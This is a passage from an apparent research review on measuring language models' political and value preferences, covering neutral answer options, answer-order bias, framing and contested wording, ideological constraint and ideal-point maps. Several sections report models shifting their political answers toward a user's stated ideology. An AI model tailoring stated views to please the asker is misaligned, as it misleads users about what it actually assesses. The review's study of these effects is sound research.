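Results from tests of social bias also suggest that adding a neutral option doesn't always change a model's preferences much. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "Prefer not to answer" to questions about social groups, and the models' preferences rarely moved by more than five percentage points. When the models did choose, they mostly gave the same answers as under forced choice. The paper warns against treating a high abstention rate as a sign that a model is unbiased. But GPT-4o never chose a country, so its sampled answers can't be compared in this way.

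*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and to decide dilemmas in which those values conflicted. It offered two neutral answers, "Equal Preference", which roughly corresponds to indifference, and "Depends", which roughly means that the comparison needs more context. In the abstract comparisons, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "Depends", while Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time. Differences this large may partly reflect habits of phrasing, so a researcher shouldn't assume that a model choosing "Equal Preference" is indifferent or that one choosing "Depends" needs more context.

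Still, the neutral answers were informative. Mahajan and colleagues ranked each model's values using only the abstract comparisons in which it took a side, then checked this ranking against its forced decisions in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 when the abstract comparisons were also forced. Forcing an answer had apparently added noise from pairs on which the model had little or no preference. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models took a side so rarely that the correlation fell to around zero or below. Mahajan and colleagues consider a ranking based on so few decisive answers unreliable.

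These results suggest that a model may have a real order among options it distinguishes clearly, while the question format produces the order among the rest. Researchers could test this for policies by asking each question with and without a neutral answer, then fitting separate rankings to the pairs on which the model takes a side and those on which it doesn't. If the ranking for pairs on which it doesn't take a side predicted held-out choices no better than chance, there would be little reason to interpret that ranking as evidence of preferences.

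A model that passes up a neutral answer doesn't necessarily have a preference. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models selection problems with a "none of the above" option. When no valid solution existed, GPT-5.2 chose that option 61% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3%. Unlike policy questions, these problems had correct answers, but the results show that some models will pick a listed option even when none is right.

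In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of comparisons needed to learn their preferences accurately. A report of indecision indicates that the reasons on the two sides are nearly balanced or both weak, which can't be inferred from a single forced choice. Flanigan and Si assume that people report their indecision honestly. A model trained to sound neutral would violate that assumption, and its neutral answers could then distort the fitted preferences as much as forced answers could.

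### Simulated voters in three countries

The most direct evidence on position effects in policy choices comes from a study by Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, which used real decisions by 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults. Each person had made at least 20 choices between pairs of policy proposals. For each choice, the researchers gave a model the person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale, and asked it to choose as that person. They also ran versions without the left–right position.

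Three models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families, answered every question with the proposals in both orders. Swapping the order changed between 12.3% and 31.2% of choices. In each of these cases the model printed the same letter both times, so its answers followed the letter rather than the policy. In the French and Brazilian tests, Gemma and Qwen leaned toward "A" and Ministral toward "B".

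When a language model strongly favors one answer letter, a fitted model of its preferences can look better than it is. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia placed simulated voters and policies on a two-dimensional map using 18 of each voter's choices, then used the map to predict the other two. The highest accuracy in the Chilean tests was 0.850, for Qwen3-14B at a temperature of 0.7. But a rule that always predicted the model's more common letter had an accuracy of 0.809, so the map added about four percentage points. Gemma 4-31B had a lower accuracy, but its map was 26.8 points more accurate than the rule.

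The French and Brazilian data show that a model's habit of choosing the same letter can also look like a substantive finding. The published files put the proposal each person chose in first position, so a program that always answered "A" would agree with every human choice in that order and with none in the reverse order. When the researchers labeled the ends of the political scale for Qwen3-32B, its agreement with French voters rose by 12.1 points in the published order but fell by 6.0 points in the reverse order. The average gain across both orders was only about three points.

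Telling the model what the scale meant also affected how often its choice changed when the options were swapped. In Chile, the share of choices that changed fell from about 31% to 25.5%, but it rose from about 24% to 37.5% in France and from about 26% to 43.1% in Brazil. If order mattered only when the options were tied, clearer information about a voter's politics would probably have reduced its effect in every country. The increases suggest that something else contributes, although the test covered only one model.

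The models were also given very little information about the people they were playing. A description such as a 45-year-old man in the middle of the political scale gives a model almost no reason to pick one transport policy over another, so many of these pairs may have been close to ties for that character. The study therefore shows that anyone who fits a ranking to policy choices needs to ask each question in both orders and compare the fit with a rule based on the option letters alone. It is weak evidence about which policies these models favor by default.

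## When the wording or the user changes the answer

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of people how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The second chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Both groups faced the same two programs, but 72% of the first group took the certain option and only 22% of the second did.

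Tversky and Kahneman argued that describing the same options differently shouldn't reverse a rational person's preference between them, a requirement usually called description invariance. Looking for cycles won't reveal a violation, because a language model may give transitive answers under each of two wordings yet rank the policies differently in each.

### Orders that survive every frame

Salant and Rubinstein's *(A, f)* (2008) represents each question as a set of options, A, paired with a frame, f. A frame is information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice, such as the order of candidates on a ballot. In the simplest case, each frame brings a different consideration to mind, and the chooser ranks the options by that consideration.

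Suppose a model compares a carbon tax, school vouchers and a border wall under two wordings.

| Policies shown | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax or vouchers | Carbon tax | Vouchers |
| Carbon tax or border wall | Carbon tax | Border wall |
| Vouchers or border wall | Vouchers | Vouchers |

Each wording yields a perfectly consistent ranking, but the two rankings differ. The first wording puts the tax first, then vouchers, then the wall. The second puts vouchers first, then the wall, then the tax. In *Beyond revealed preference* (2009), Bernheim and Rangel propose a cautious rule for such cases, which counts x as better than y only if the chooser never picks y when x is available. Here the rule only ranks vouchers above the wall, because that is the only comparison on which both wordings agree.

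A fitted ranking would hide this. If a researcher pools the answers from both wordings and fits a Bradley–Terry model, vouchers rank first, the tax second and the wall third, an order the language model didn't follow under either wording. The fit also predicts that the language model picks vouchers over the tax about 68% of the time, but it actually does so 50% of the time.

The two comparisons that fail the cautious rule aren't ties. If the model were indifferent between the tax and vouchers, and between the tax and the wall, it should also be indifferent between vouchers and the wall, but it always picks vouchers. The rule therefore gives an incomplete order, which no single set of utilities can represent.

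Bernheim and Rangel's relation can't contain a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A chooser offered all three has to pick one, say B. But A was available, so A doesn't beat B. This argument needs a menu of three, which a study of pairwise answers doesn't include. With pairs alone, Salant and Rubinstein need an extra condition to exclude cycles. An option that wins from two menus, each in some frame, must also win from the combined menu in some frame. A cycle can appear in the pairs-only version of the relation only if the model repeats that same cycle in every frame, so one frame with a consistent ranking rules out cycles.

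The rule has other limits. Adding frames can only remove comparisons, so the size of the surviving order depends partly on how many frames the researcher tried. When answers are sampled, the rule's "never" would again have to mean "very rarely". The surviving order may also reflect more than preference. Salant and Rubinstein describe a chooser who considers only the first options that come to mind, with the number varying by frame, and picks the best of them. For this chooser, A beats B in every frame only if A is both better and quicker to come to mind, so researchers can't separate the two using the surviving order.

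### Rewordings with no political content

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the prompt affected the utilities they fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the question and replaced the labels "A" and "B" with pairs such as "Red" and "Blue". They also put the questions after long, unrelated software logs. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated.

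A high correlation leaves room for many changed answers. If two sets of utilities follow bell curves and correlate at r, the share of pairs that switch order between them is

arccos(r) / π.

That is about 10% of pairs when r is 0.95 and 4.5% when r is 0.99. Most of these will be pairs the model rates as nearly equal. The correlation also can't detect a shift that affects every option equally.

Stances on political disputes appear less stable. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, with three paraphrases of each direct question. In 42 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, at least one paraphrase produced the opposite stance. These reversals were concentrated on a few issues. Eight of the nine models reversed their stance on which side is justified in Kashmir, while none did on whether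 women should have the same rights as men. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.9, so some reversals are probably random, but even random reversals should be most common where a model has no clear preference.

Alali and colleagues then tried four stronger changes: adding an argument for the opposing side, adding arguments for both sides, reversing the question, and translating it into a local language. The models kept the same stance under all four changes in 118 of the 216 combinations. Grok-3-mini changed stance on 5 of the 24 issues and Mistral-7B on 19. Not every change in stance was a contradiction, because one of the "reversed" questions asked whether Israelis, rather than Palestinians, are entitled to their land, and a model can consistently answer yes to both versions.

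Translation had the largest effect, and models tended to favor the side whose language the prompt used. This may not conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' results, because changing the language can be trivial for one question and political for another. Someone who asks in Greek who is right about the Aegean islands hints at the answer they would like, but someone who asks in Greek whether a kayak is better than a parrot does not.

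Some researchers now discard unstable answers before they draw conclusions. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) put each politician's social media post to a model in seven ways: five multiple-choice questions, a reply and a comment. They drop a case if these three methods produce both support and opposition, or if no two methods agree. This is similar to the cautious rule. The filter makes the remaining stances look consistent, so the share of dropped cases matters as much as the stances themselves.

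### Contested terms and loaded premises

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of politically loaded wording. They tested ten models on ten topics, including abortion, immigration and gun control, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Seven models were open-weight (the developer publishes the trained parameters) and three were closed. Not every topic applied in every country, which left 23 combinations of topic and country.

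The study had three treatments:

- Contested terms: two versions of the same question used each side's vocabulary. One pair asked whether the UK should give military aid to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion", or to "the Kiev regime" after "Russia's special military operation".
- Premises: the question contained a claim that one side tends to make, such as that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, or that immigration depresses wages.
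- User biography: a short self-description came before a neutral survey question.

For the first two treatments, the models answered on a five-point scale of agreement and in up to 50 words of free text. Three of the same ten models scored the free-text answers. The researchers ran each of these prompts five times. These aren't pairwise answers, but a model that changes sides on military aid would presumably also change some of its choices between military aid and another policy.

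A reversal means that the two versions of a question produced answers on opposite sides of the midpoint.

| Answer format | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | 24.0% | 7.3% |
| Free text | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| Average | 16.9% | 4.2% |

Reversal rates differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the five-point scale, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in at most 0.9%. The free-text rate for open-weight models is uncertain, since it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model did the scoring.

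Many answers moved without crossing the midpoint. Across all ten models and both formats, answers differed by an average of 0.74 points between the two vocabularies, and every model moved toward the side whose terms the question used.

Premises produced a larger average gap, 1.14 points, but this gap is weaker evidence of inconsistency because the opposing premises were different statements. A model can consistently agree both that immigrants are net taxpayers and that immigration lowers some wages. On the five-point scale, the open-weight models' average agreement was 4.29 with one side's claims and 2.47 with the other side's. Reversing the second score so that high values favor the same side gives 3.53, which is 0.76 below the first, and this difference is the "premise effect". A model could produce it by agreeing strongly with some claims and disagreeing mildly with others, without changing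 its answer to any of them. One free-text question was how immigration depresses wages, and a model that simply answers it will seem to take that side.

The results for contested terms are compatible with the high correlations in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues made changes that favored neither side, and their 500 outcomes ranged from trivial gifts to catastrophes, so most pairs had an obvious order. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues chose disputed questions and changed the words that signal a side. A model's answers could stay consistent under the first kind of change and still shift under the second.

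### Whether two wordings ask the same question

"Illegal immigrant" and "undocumented migrant" refer to the same people, but the first presents them as lawbreakers and the second as people who lack papers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues concede that their paired terms aren't strictly equivalent, because a label can imply a claim. A model that answers the two versions differently may be answering two different questions, in which case description invariance would not apply.

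This objection has some force for the Ukraine example. "Unprovoked" is a claim about how the war began, and anyone who accepts it has another reason to support military aid. The objection is weaker for the immigration terms, since both phrases make clear that the people lack legal status. The average effect of contested terms was smallest for immigration, at 0.28 points, compared with 1.10 for the war in Gaza and 1.01 for gun control. Part of the difference could arise because the terms for some topics assert more than the terms for others, but the topics also differ in other ways.

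A loaded word in a question is poor evidence about the world. A model's training data includes a great deal about how the war in Ukraine began, so one adjective from an anonymous user should hardly change its answer. If it does, the answer depends on how the latest user worded the question, which also makes it hard to fit a stable ranking.

Two experiments would help show how much the objection explains. In the first, the prompt would define the group as people who live in the country without legal permission, then use one label or the other. Any remaining difference in the answers couldn't come from uncertainty about who the question concerns. In the second, the researcher would ask the model directly about the claim in the label, such as whether Russia's invasion was unprovoked. If the model gave the same answer with both wordings but still changed its position on military aid, a changed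 belief about that claim couldn't explain the shift.

Accepting the objection in full would also limit what anyone can report about a model's politics. If wording a policy differently makes it a different option, a ranking fitted with one side's terms doesn't cover the policies as the other side would describe them.

### What the model knows about the user

Whether a user's politics count as a frame depends on the question. Salant and Rubinstein exclude from frames any information that is relevant to the choice, as when a matchmaker's best choice of husband depends on who the bride is. If a conservative user asks which policy best fits her values, a model should take her conservatism into account. If she asks which policy the government should implement, her politics don't make either policy better, so giving her a different answer than other users violates description invariance.

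Macmillan-Scott and colleagues combined five attributes into 2,700 biographies and put survey questions after each one. Stated ideology had by far the largest effect, while race, gender, age and education had small effects. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.83 to 1.48 points for the six open-weight models in this part of the study, and was 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. The researchers left out Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because it gave usable answers to only 59% of these prompts, with more failures for conservative users than for liberal ones.

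A user's stated party can reverse a model's apparent lean. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models the 500 questions from a U.S. survey series that most divided Democrats and Republicans. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70–77% of questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and rose to 85–93% when the user identified as a progressive Democrat.

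The paper reports that models moved eight times as far for the conservative user as for the progressive one, measured by the distance between the model's answers and those of each party's supporters. The asymmetry is smaller when measured in shares of questions, at 28–62 percentage points for the conservative and 10–17 for the progressive. Törnberg and Schimmel attribute much of it to the fact that models that already answer like Democrats have little room to move further left.

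They also suggest that models lean left by default partly because they assume the person asking wants left-leaning answers. When asked which answer the user hoped to hear, the models named the Democratic one 75% of the time with no user information, 87% with the progressive user and 19% with the conservative user. But a model may assume that the user wants whatever answer the model considers right. Three nonpartisan user descriptions, such as a student doing civics homework, barely changed the answers. The default lean therefore isn't specific to one imagined type of user, although it disappears when the user is conservative.

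Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry in most models. Six of eight shifted their answers more for a liberal user than for a conservative one, compared with their answers to a user who claimed to be ideologically neutral. The baselines differ between the studies, since a "neutral" user isn't the same as an unknown one, and so do the models and questions. It is too early to conclude that models in general defer more to conservatives.

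A user's stated opinion and group membership have separate effects on a model's answers. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a news item with evidence for both sides of a policy question and asked for commentary. The prompt also included a political profile of the user, a first-person opinion, both or neither. Three models, two of them among the 13, scored the replies from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

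| Model | Gap between right- and left-wing profiles | Gap between right- and left-wing opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |

The negative figure means that Kimi-K2.5 moved away from the opinion the user expressed. Across all 13 models, those that responded most to profiles tended to respond least to opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76). A study that varied only one of the two could therefore make a model look stable when it isn't. Part of the profile effect may come from the instructions, which told the model that it was writing for a user with that background and so invited tailoring.

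When both signals were present, their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. When they conflicted because a user with the profile of a committed conservative argued for a left-wing position, Kimi-K2.5's answers still moved 6.9 points to the right, apparently because the views typical of such users influenced the model more than this user's argument did.

The user can also affect whether a model answers at all. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six systems in 7,500 conversations. Scripted users revealed their views over several turns, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers, and its position differed by about three points on a ten-point scale between strongly conservative and strongly liberal users. Claude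 Opus 4.8 took a position 35% of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else. Google's Gemma 4 never took one. Forced choice would remove this difference in willingness to answer, and discarding refusals would leave data on Claude mostly from its conversations with conservatives.

Timoneda also shows that the effect depends on the topic. All six systems adjusted their views on pineapple pizza to match the user's taste, while five of the six did not change their views on climate change or Nazism for any user. Grok 4.3 adjusted its answers on gun control to suit users who had discussed only abortion, so it must have inferred their wider politics. A user's influence on a ranking may therefore be strongest for the contested policies that researchers most want to place on a political scale.

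### Random variation and movement toward the user

An average of 50% can mean that a model is undecided or that it tends to agree with whoever is asking. Suppose one model chooses a carbon tax over vouchers half the time for all users, while another chooses the tax 90% of the time for liberal users and 10% of the time for conservative users. If there are equal numbers of liberal and conservative users, both models average 50%.

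Asking the same question repeatedly can distinguish the undecided model from the agreeable one. Two answers from the undecided model differ half the time, whether they go to the same user or to different users. Two answers from the agreeable model differ 18% of the time when they go to the same user, but 82% of the time when one goes to a liberal and the other to a conservative. When the liberal and the conservative get different answers, 81 times out of 82 each gets the policy associated with their own side. Random variation would produce as many differences in the opposite direction.

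Törnberg and Schimmel checked for random variation by asking the main questions four times at a temperature of 1. Most repetitions produced the same answer. Answers varied most for the conservative user, but even then the typical variation was about a fifth of the average shift that the user's identity caused. The asymmetry between the two users also remained at temperature 0.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) provides a baseline for ordinary chat interfaces. Vasilyev had five chatbot configurations score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. When he repeated the same prompt on the same day, the score changed sign in under 1% of cases for the Claude models, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini. The next day, with the list in a new order, scores differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Another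 24 days added only 0.06 to 0.14 points to the difference for every configuration except Mistral, whose service changed during the month.

By this standard, the 24.0% reversal rate for open-weight models under contested terms is far too high to be mostly random. The rates for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.9% or less, are no higher than repetition alone might produce. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ. It also covers only reversals, and the average answers of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still moved measurably toward the side whose terms the question used.

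If a model consistently shifts toward the user's politics, its rankings could be orderly but reveal little about its own lean. Suppose its utilities for a liberal user are 4 for a carbon tax, 3 for ending the death penalty, 2 for vouchers and 1 for a border wall, and that both right-wing policies gain 4 when the user is conservative. The ranking for the conservative is then vouchers, wall, tax, ending the death penalty. Both users' rankings are transitive, but only two comparisons survive the cautious rule: the tax over ending the death penalty, and vouchers over the wall. Neither shows whether the model favors the left or the right.

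With a smaller shift of 2.5, the model would still prefer the tax to the wall for both users, which would be evidence of a political lean. The studies of user identity described here measured agreement, survey answers or free text rather than choices between two policies, so they don't show how many choices between left-wing and right-wing policies would stay the same for both users. To find out, researchers would need to give a model the same policy pairs for users from both sides, repeating each pair enough times to tell a change of preference from chance.

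## Whether a consistent ranking is an ideology

A model could rank a carbon tax first, a longer border wall second, an end to the federal death penalty third and school vouchers last, however the questions are worded and whoever asks them. That ranking is transitive and stable, but it alternates between the left's policies and the right's, so it doesn't put the model on either side. Only eight of the 24 possible rankings of these policies put both of one side's policies above both of the other's.

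In an ideology, some views help predict others. Philip Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, called this constraint and defined it as an observer's success in predicting a person's other attitudes from one known attitude. For example, an American of his day who opposed expanding Social Security probably also opposed federal aid to education and steeply progressive taxes. Transitivity doesn't support such predictions. Knowing that a model prefers the carbon tax to the wall doesn't help us predict whether it prefers vouchers to ending the death penalty.

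### Views that go together

Converse compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a sample of the national electorate. Most voters had opinions, but their view on one issue only weakly predicted their view on another. Converse measured how strongly views on different issues went together, with 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one. Between domestic issues, the average was 0.53 among candidates and 0.23 among the public. Between issues and party preference, it was 0.39 among candidates and 0.11 among the public.

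Logic explains little of this constraint. Nobody can consistently want higher spending, lower taxes and a smaller deficit, but any view on a carbon tax is logically compatible with any view on the death penalty. Converse argued that a few people assemble views into packages and that others absorb the packages as natural wholes, so people can learn which views go together without learning why.

A language model could easily learn these packages from its training text. If its own answers follow them, it has constraint in the sense that some of its answers predict others. Converse also gave a stricter definition, which requires a change in one belief to cause changes in others. Researchers could test this by training a model to change its answer on one policy and then asking about the rest.

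Evidence on such changes is indirect. Phan and colleagues' training moved Qwen3-14B's policy choices toward the center, but we can't tell from their average score whether many policies moved together or a few moved a lot. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gave Llama and Qwen models descriptions of people to play. The models' shifts were concentrated on specific issues, with no general drift to the left or right. That suggests weak constraint, although some descriptions may have contained cues about particular issues.

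### Choosing the nearer policy

Political scientists often represent constraint as a position on a line. Each policy has a position, the chooser has an ideal point, and the chooser picks whichever of two policies is nearer to that point.

Suppose three health policies lie on a left–right scale: government insurance for everyone at −2, a public plan that competes with private insurers at 0, and subsidies for private insurance at 1. A chooser that prefers policies closer to its ideal point of −0.3 ranks the public plan first (0.3 away), the subsidies second (1.3 away) and government insurance last (1.7 away).

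This chooser is slightly left of zero, but it picks the subsidies over government insurance because the subsidies are closer to its position. Counting how often a model chooses the left's policy can therefore mislead if one side's listed policies are more extreme than the other's.

Each pair of policies divides the line at the midpoint between them, so the three pairs create four regions.

| Ideal point | Ranking |
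|---|---|
| Below −1 | Government insurance, public plan, subsidies |
| −1 to −0.5 | Public plan, government insurance, subsidies |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | Public plan, subsidies, government insurance |
| Above 0.5 | Subsidies, public plan, government insurance |

No ideal point on this line puts the public plan last. A chooser who prefers government insurance to the public plan must be left of −1, and one who prefers the subsidies to the public plan must be right of 0.5, and no point is both. Yet a ranking with government insurance first, subsidies second and the public plan last is transitive, and someone might reasonably hold it if they think that a purely public or purely private system works better than a mixture.

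Researchers who know the order of policies on a left–right line, but not the distances between them, can test whether preferences are single-peaked. *Single-Peakedness Does Not Prevent Leapfrogging under Abstention* (2026) describes this condition: policies on the same side of the favorite must rank by closeness to it, but two policies on opposite sides can rank in either order. Four of the six possible rankings of three policies pass, but only 64 of the 5,040 rankings of seven do, so passing with seven policies is good evidence that the left–right order influenced the choices.

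*Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory* (2025) recounts Duncan Black's 1948 result that majority votes don't form cycles when every voter's preferences are single-peaked on the same line. The same holds for a model that switches between such rankings, so if its majority answers form a genuine cycle, the cause can't be a mixture of positions on one left–right scale.

To allow for answers that vary, researchers turn closeness into a utility. *pumBayes* (2025), which presents software for estimating ideal points, uses −(β − x)² plus random noise, where β is the ideal point and x is the option's position. In the example, the utilities are −0.09 for the public plan, −1.69 for the subsidies and −2.89 for government insurance. If these are the Bradley–Terry scores, the chooser picks the public plan over government insurance 94% of the time, the public plan over the subsidies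 83%, and the subsidies over government insurance 77%. A Bradley–Terry model would fit these answers perfectly, but it would fit just as well if the public plan had the lowest score, so a good fit is not evidence of an ideal point.

The positions of the policies also can't come only from the model under study. With a single chooser, a researcher can fit any transitive ranking by putting the ideal point at zero and placing each policy at a distance that matches its rank. Studies of legislatures avoid this problem because hundreds of legislators vote on the same bills.

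Extra dimensions also weaken the test. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) describes the general model, in which voters and options are points in a space and each voter ranks the options by distance. If three policies sit at the corners of a triangle, each of the six possible rankings fits a voter located somewhere in the space.

### The map in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues built a political map from the choices of many language models and simulated politicians. They wrote 150 policy proposals for the United States, in areas such as health care, education and immigration, and fitted utilities to each model's forced choices. They also had Llama 3.3 70B play more than 30 politicians and party averages, and fitted utilities to those answers. This gave each model or simulated politician 150 utilities, one for each proposal.

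The paper used principal component analysis to reduce these lists to a map. The first axis is the weighted sum of the 150 utilities that varies most across the lists, and the second is the uncorrelated weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation. Left and right separated clearly along the first axis, and most current models sat close together. The paper describes this as consistent with earlier reports of a left lean.

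The clear left–right axis is evidence of constraint mainly among the simulated politicians. Because the language models clustered together, much of the variation probably came from the politicians, and the analysis would pick out whatever separated Democrats from Republicans. It can then place any list of utilities on the map, even one from a program that prefers longer descriptions. A model could land near the Democrats because it agrees with them on most policies, or because it agrees with them on a few heavily weighted ones.

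Mazeika and colleagues caution that the map's axes have no predefined meaning. The middle of the map depends on who is included, so it doesn't represent political neutrality. Adding ten more Republicans would move the average to the right, and every language model would appear further to the left of it even though the models' answers were the same.

The simulated politicians may also be an unreliable basis for comparison. Llama 3.3 70B's training data ends in December 2023, and the model may exaggerate party differences or let its own preferences affect every role. Researchers could check the simulated choices against the real politicians' votes.

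The map would be more informative if researchers measured how much of each ranking it explains. They could test how well a model's position on the main axis predicts its choices across the 11,175 possible pairs of the 150 policies, compared with its full set of utilities. If the position predicted them almost as well, the model's ranking would be largely ideological. If it did much worse, the map would be leaving out a lot of the ranking.

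### Models beside legislators, justices and voters

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares models with real people. The 2026 version covers 43 models. In each prompt, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives, a Supreme Court justice or a voter, and to decide something that real people in that role had decided.

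| Role | Material | Comparison group | Where the models fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the House | 1,221 floor votes since 2007 | 1,327 members of Congress | Across nearly the whole gap between the parties |
| Justice | 1,749 cases, 2006–2026 | 16 justices | All to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy |
| Voter | 46 questions from a 2022 survey | 60,000 voters | All on the Democratic side, some further left than the average strong Democrat |

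The order of the models changed too. Phi 3.5 MoE was among the most liberal models on the bills and among the most conservative on the survey. Because the role, the material and the comparison group all changed together, these results can't show which of them mattered most.

An overall survey score can also hide large differences between issues. On a scale where the average strong Democrat scores 0 and the average strong Republican scores 1, Mistral Large scored −0.46 on immigration and −0.34 on abortion, but 0.84 on policing. GPT-4o scored 0 or below on all eight issues. Each issue had only a few questions, so one answer could change a score a lot.

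On health care, 32 of the 39 models with usable answers got exactly the same score. This makes Converse's measure hard to apply to language models, because it requires respondents who disagree. When nearly every model gives the same answers on health care, those answers can't help predict which models differ on policing.

### One-sided answers and consistent answers

Aldahoul and colleagues instead measured each chooser's consistency separately. They coded every conservative answer as +1 and every liberal answer as −1, and calculated the variance. The variance averaged 0.60 for the models and 0.61 for strong partisans, compared with 0.79 for the median voter. They conclude that models are about as ideologically consistent as strong partisans.

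When answers can take only these two values, the variance depends entirely on the share of conservative answers, p:

variance = 4p(1 − p).

When most answers are liberal, a variance of 0.60 means that about 18% were conservative, and 0.79 means about 27%. The variance doesn't depend on which questions received the conservative answers. A program that answered at random, with an 18% chance of a conservative answer each time, would also score about 0.6. A centrist whose answers all followed from one ideal point could give half liberal and half conservative answers and score 1, the maximum for inconsistency.

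The variance therefore measures how one-sided the answers are. Aldahoul and colleagues also measured how precisely a statistical model estimated each chooser's ideal point. But in the type of model they fitted, that precision depends mainly on the chooser's position on the scale, so this measure doesn't solve the problem.

Political scientists disagree about what mixed answers mean even when people give them. In *Moderates*, Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2022) found that most Americans who give a mix of liberal and conservative answers are genuine centrists. Aldahoul and colleagues cite a later critique that attributes this finding to the statistical method and argues that many of these voters hold strong views that offset each other.

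A better test for a language model would be to estimate its ideal point from its answers to half of the survey questions, using positions fitted to human voters, and then predict its answers to the other half. For a model that gives 18% conservative answers, always guessing the liberal answer would be right 82% of the time. If the ideal point predicted no better than that, the model would have a lean but little further ideological structure.

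The models were less one-sided on bills and court cases because, as Aldahoul and colleagues explain, the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is conservative. The models' median variance was 0.66 on bills, equivalent to siding with the same party about 79% of the time, and 0.99 on cases, equivalent to about 55%. For members of Congress, the median is equivalent to voting with their own party about 95% of the time.

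If they are right, the models' one-sided survey answers depend partly on recognizing which side a proposal belongs to. Legislators also rely on cues from party leaders, so this doesn't distinguish the models from people. A fairer comparison would give human partisans the same short descriptions without party cues.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Aldahoul and colleagues also compared base models with versions developers trained to follow instructions. They asked each model the survey questions five times in each of two answer orders. On the 2022 survey's scale, the average strong Democrat scored about −3 and the average strong Republican about +4.

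| Model | Shift to the left after tuning | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 points | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The tuned versions were further left and, by this measure, more consistent, but these are largely the same finding. Qwen's share of conservative answers fell from 46% to 20%, which both moved it left and lowered its variance. Tuning may also have organized its views better, but we can't tell from the variance.

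The base models' place near the center is less certain than the tuned models' place near strong Democrats, because a model that answered at random would also land near the center, with a variance close to 1. The three base models gave mostly the same answers when the order of the options was swapped, which is evidence against pure randomness. The researchers excluded a fourth, the base version of Mistral Nemo, because it always chose whichever answer came first.

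Answers can vary with wording as well as order. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites research that found surveys unsuitable for assessing bias in base models because the models' answers changed too much when the questions were reworded. Repeating the comparison with several wordings would show whether the base models have centrist views or just no stable ones.

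### One ideology or a different one for each role

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that a language model has "a family of conditional response distributions" rather than a single underlying ideology. They mean that its pattern of answers depends on the role, the instructions and other features of the setup.

Their robustness tests only partly support this. They asked 92 survey questions with the original voter prompt and five variations, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when the answers are identical. The averages below cover the 33 models that took a side on at least half the questions in every version.

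| Change to the voter prompt | Average agreement with the original |
|---|---|
| Replacing "pretend" with another verb | 0.77 |
| Removing the role | 0.72 |
| Asking the model to answer as a language model | 0.62 |

Individual answers vary more with the choice of verb than Aldahoul and colleagues suggest when they describe the positions as essentially invariant to it. If a model supports half of the proposals, a kappa of 0.7 means about 15% of its answers changed. Repeating an identical prompt usually gave a kappa above 0.95, so random variation can't explain most of these changes.

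Still, removing the voter role changed the answers only slightly more than replacing one verb did. If the role had produced the political pattern, removing it should have had a much larger effect. For models that answer survey questions, the results look more like one fairly stable pattern that is somewhat sensitive to wording.

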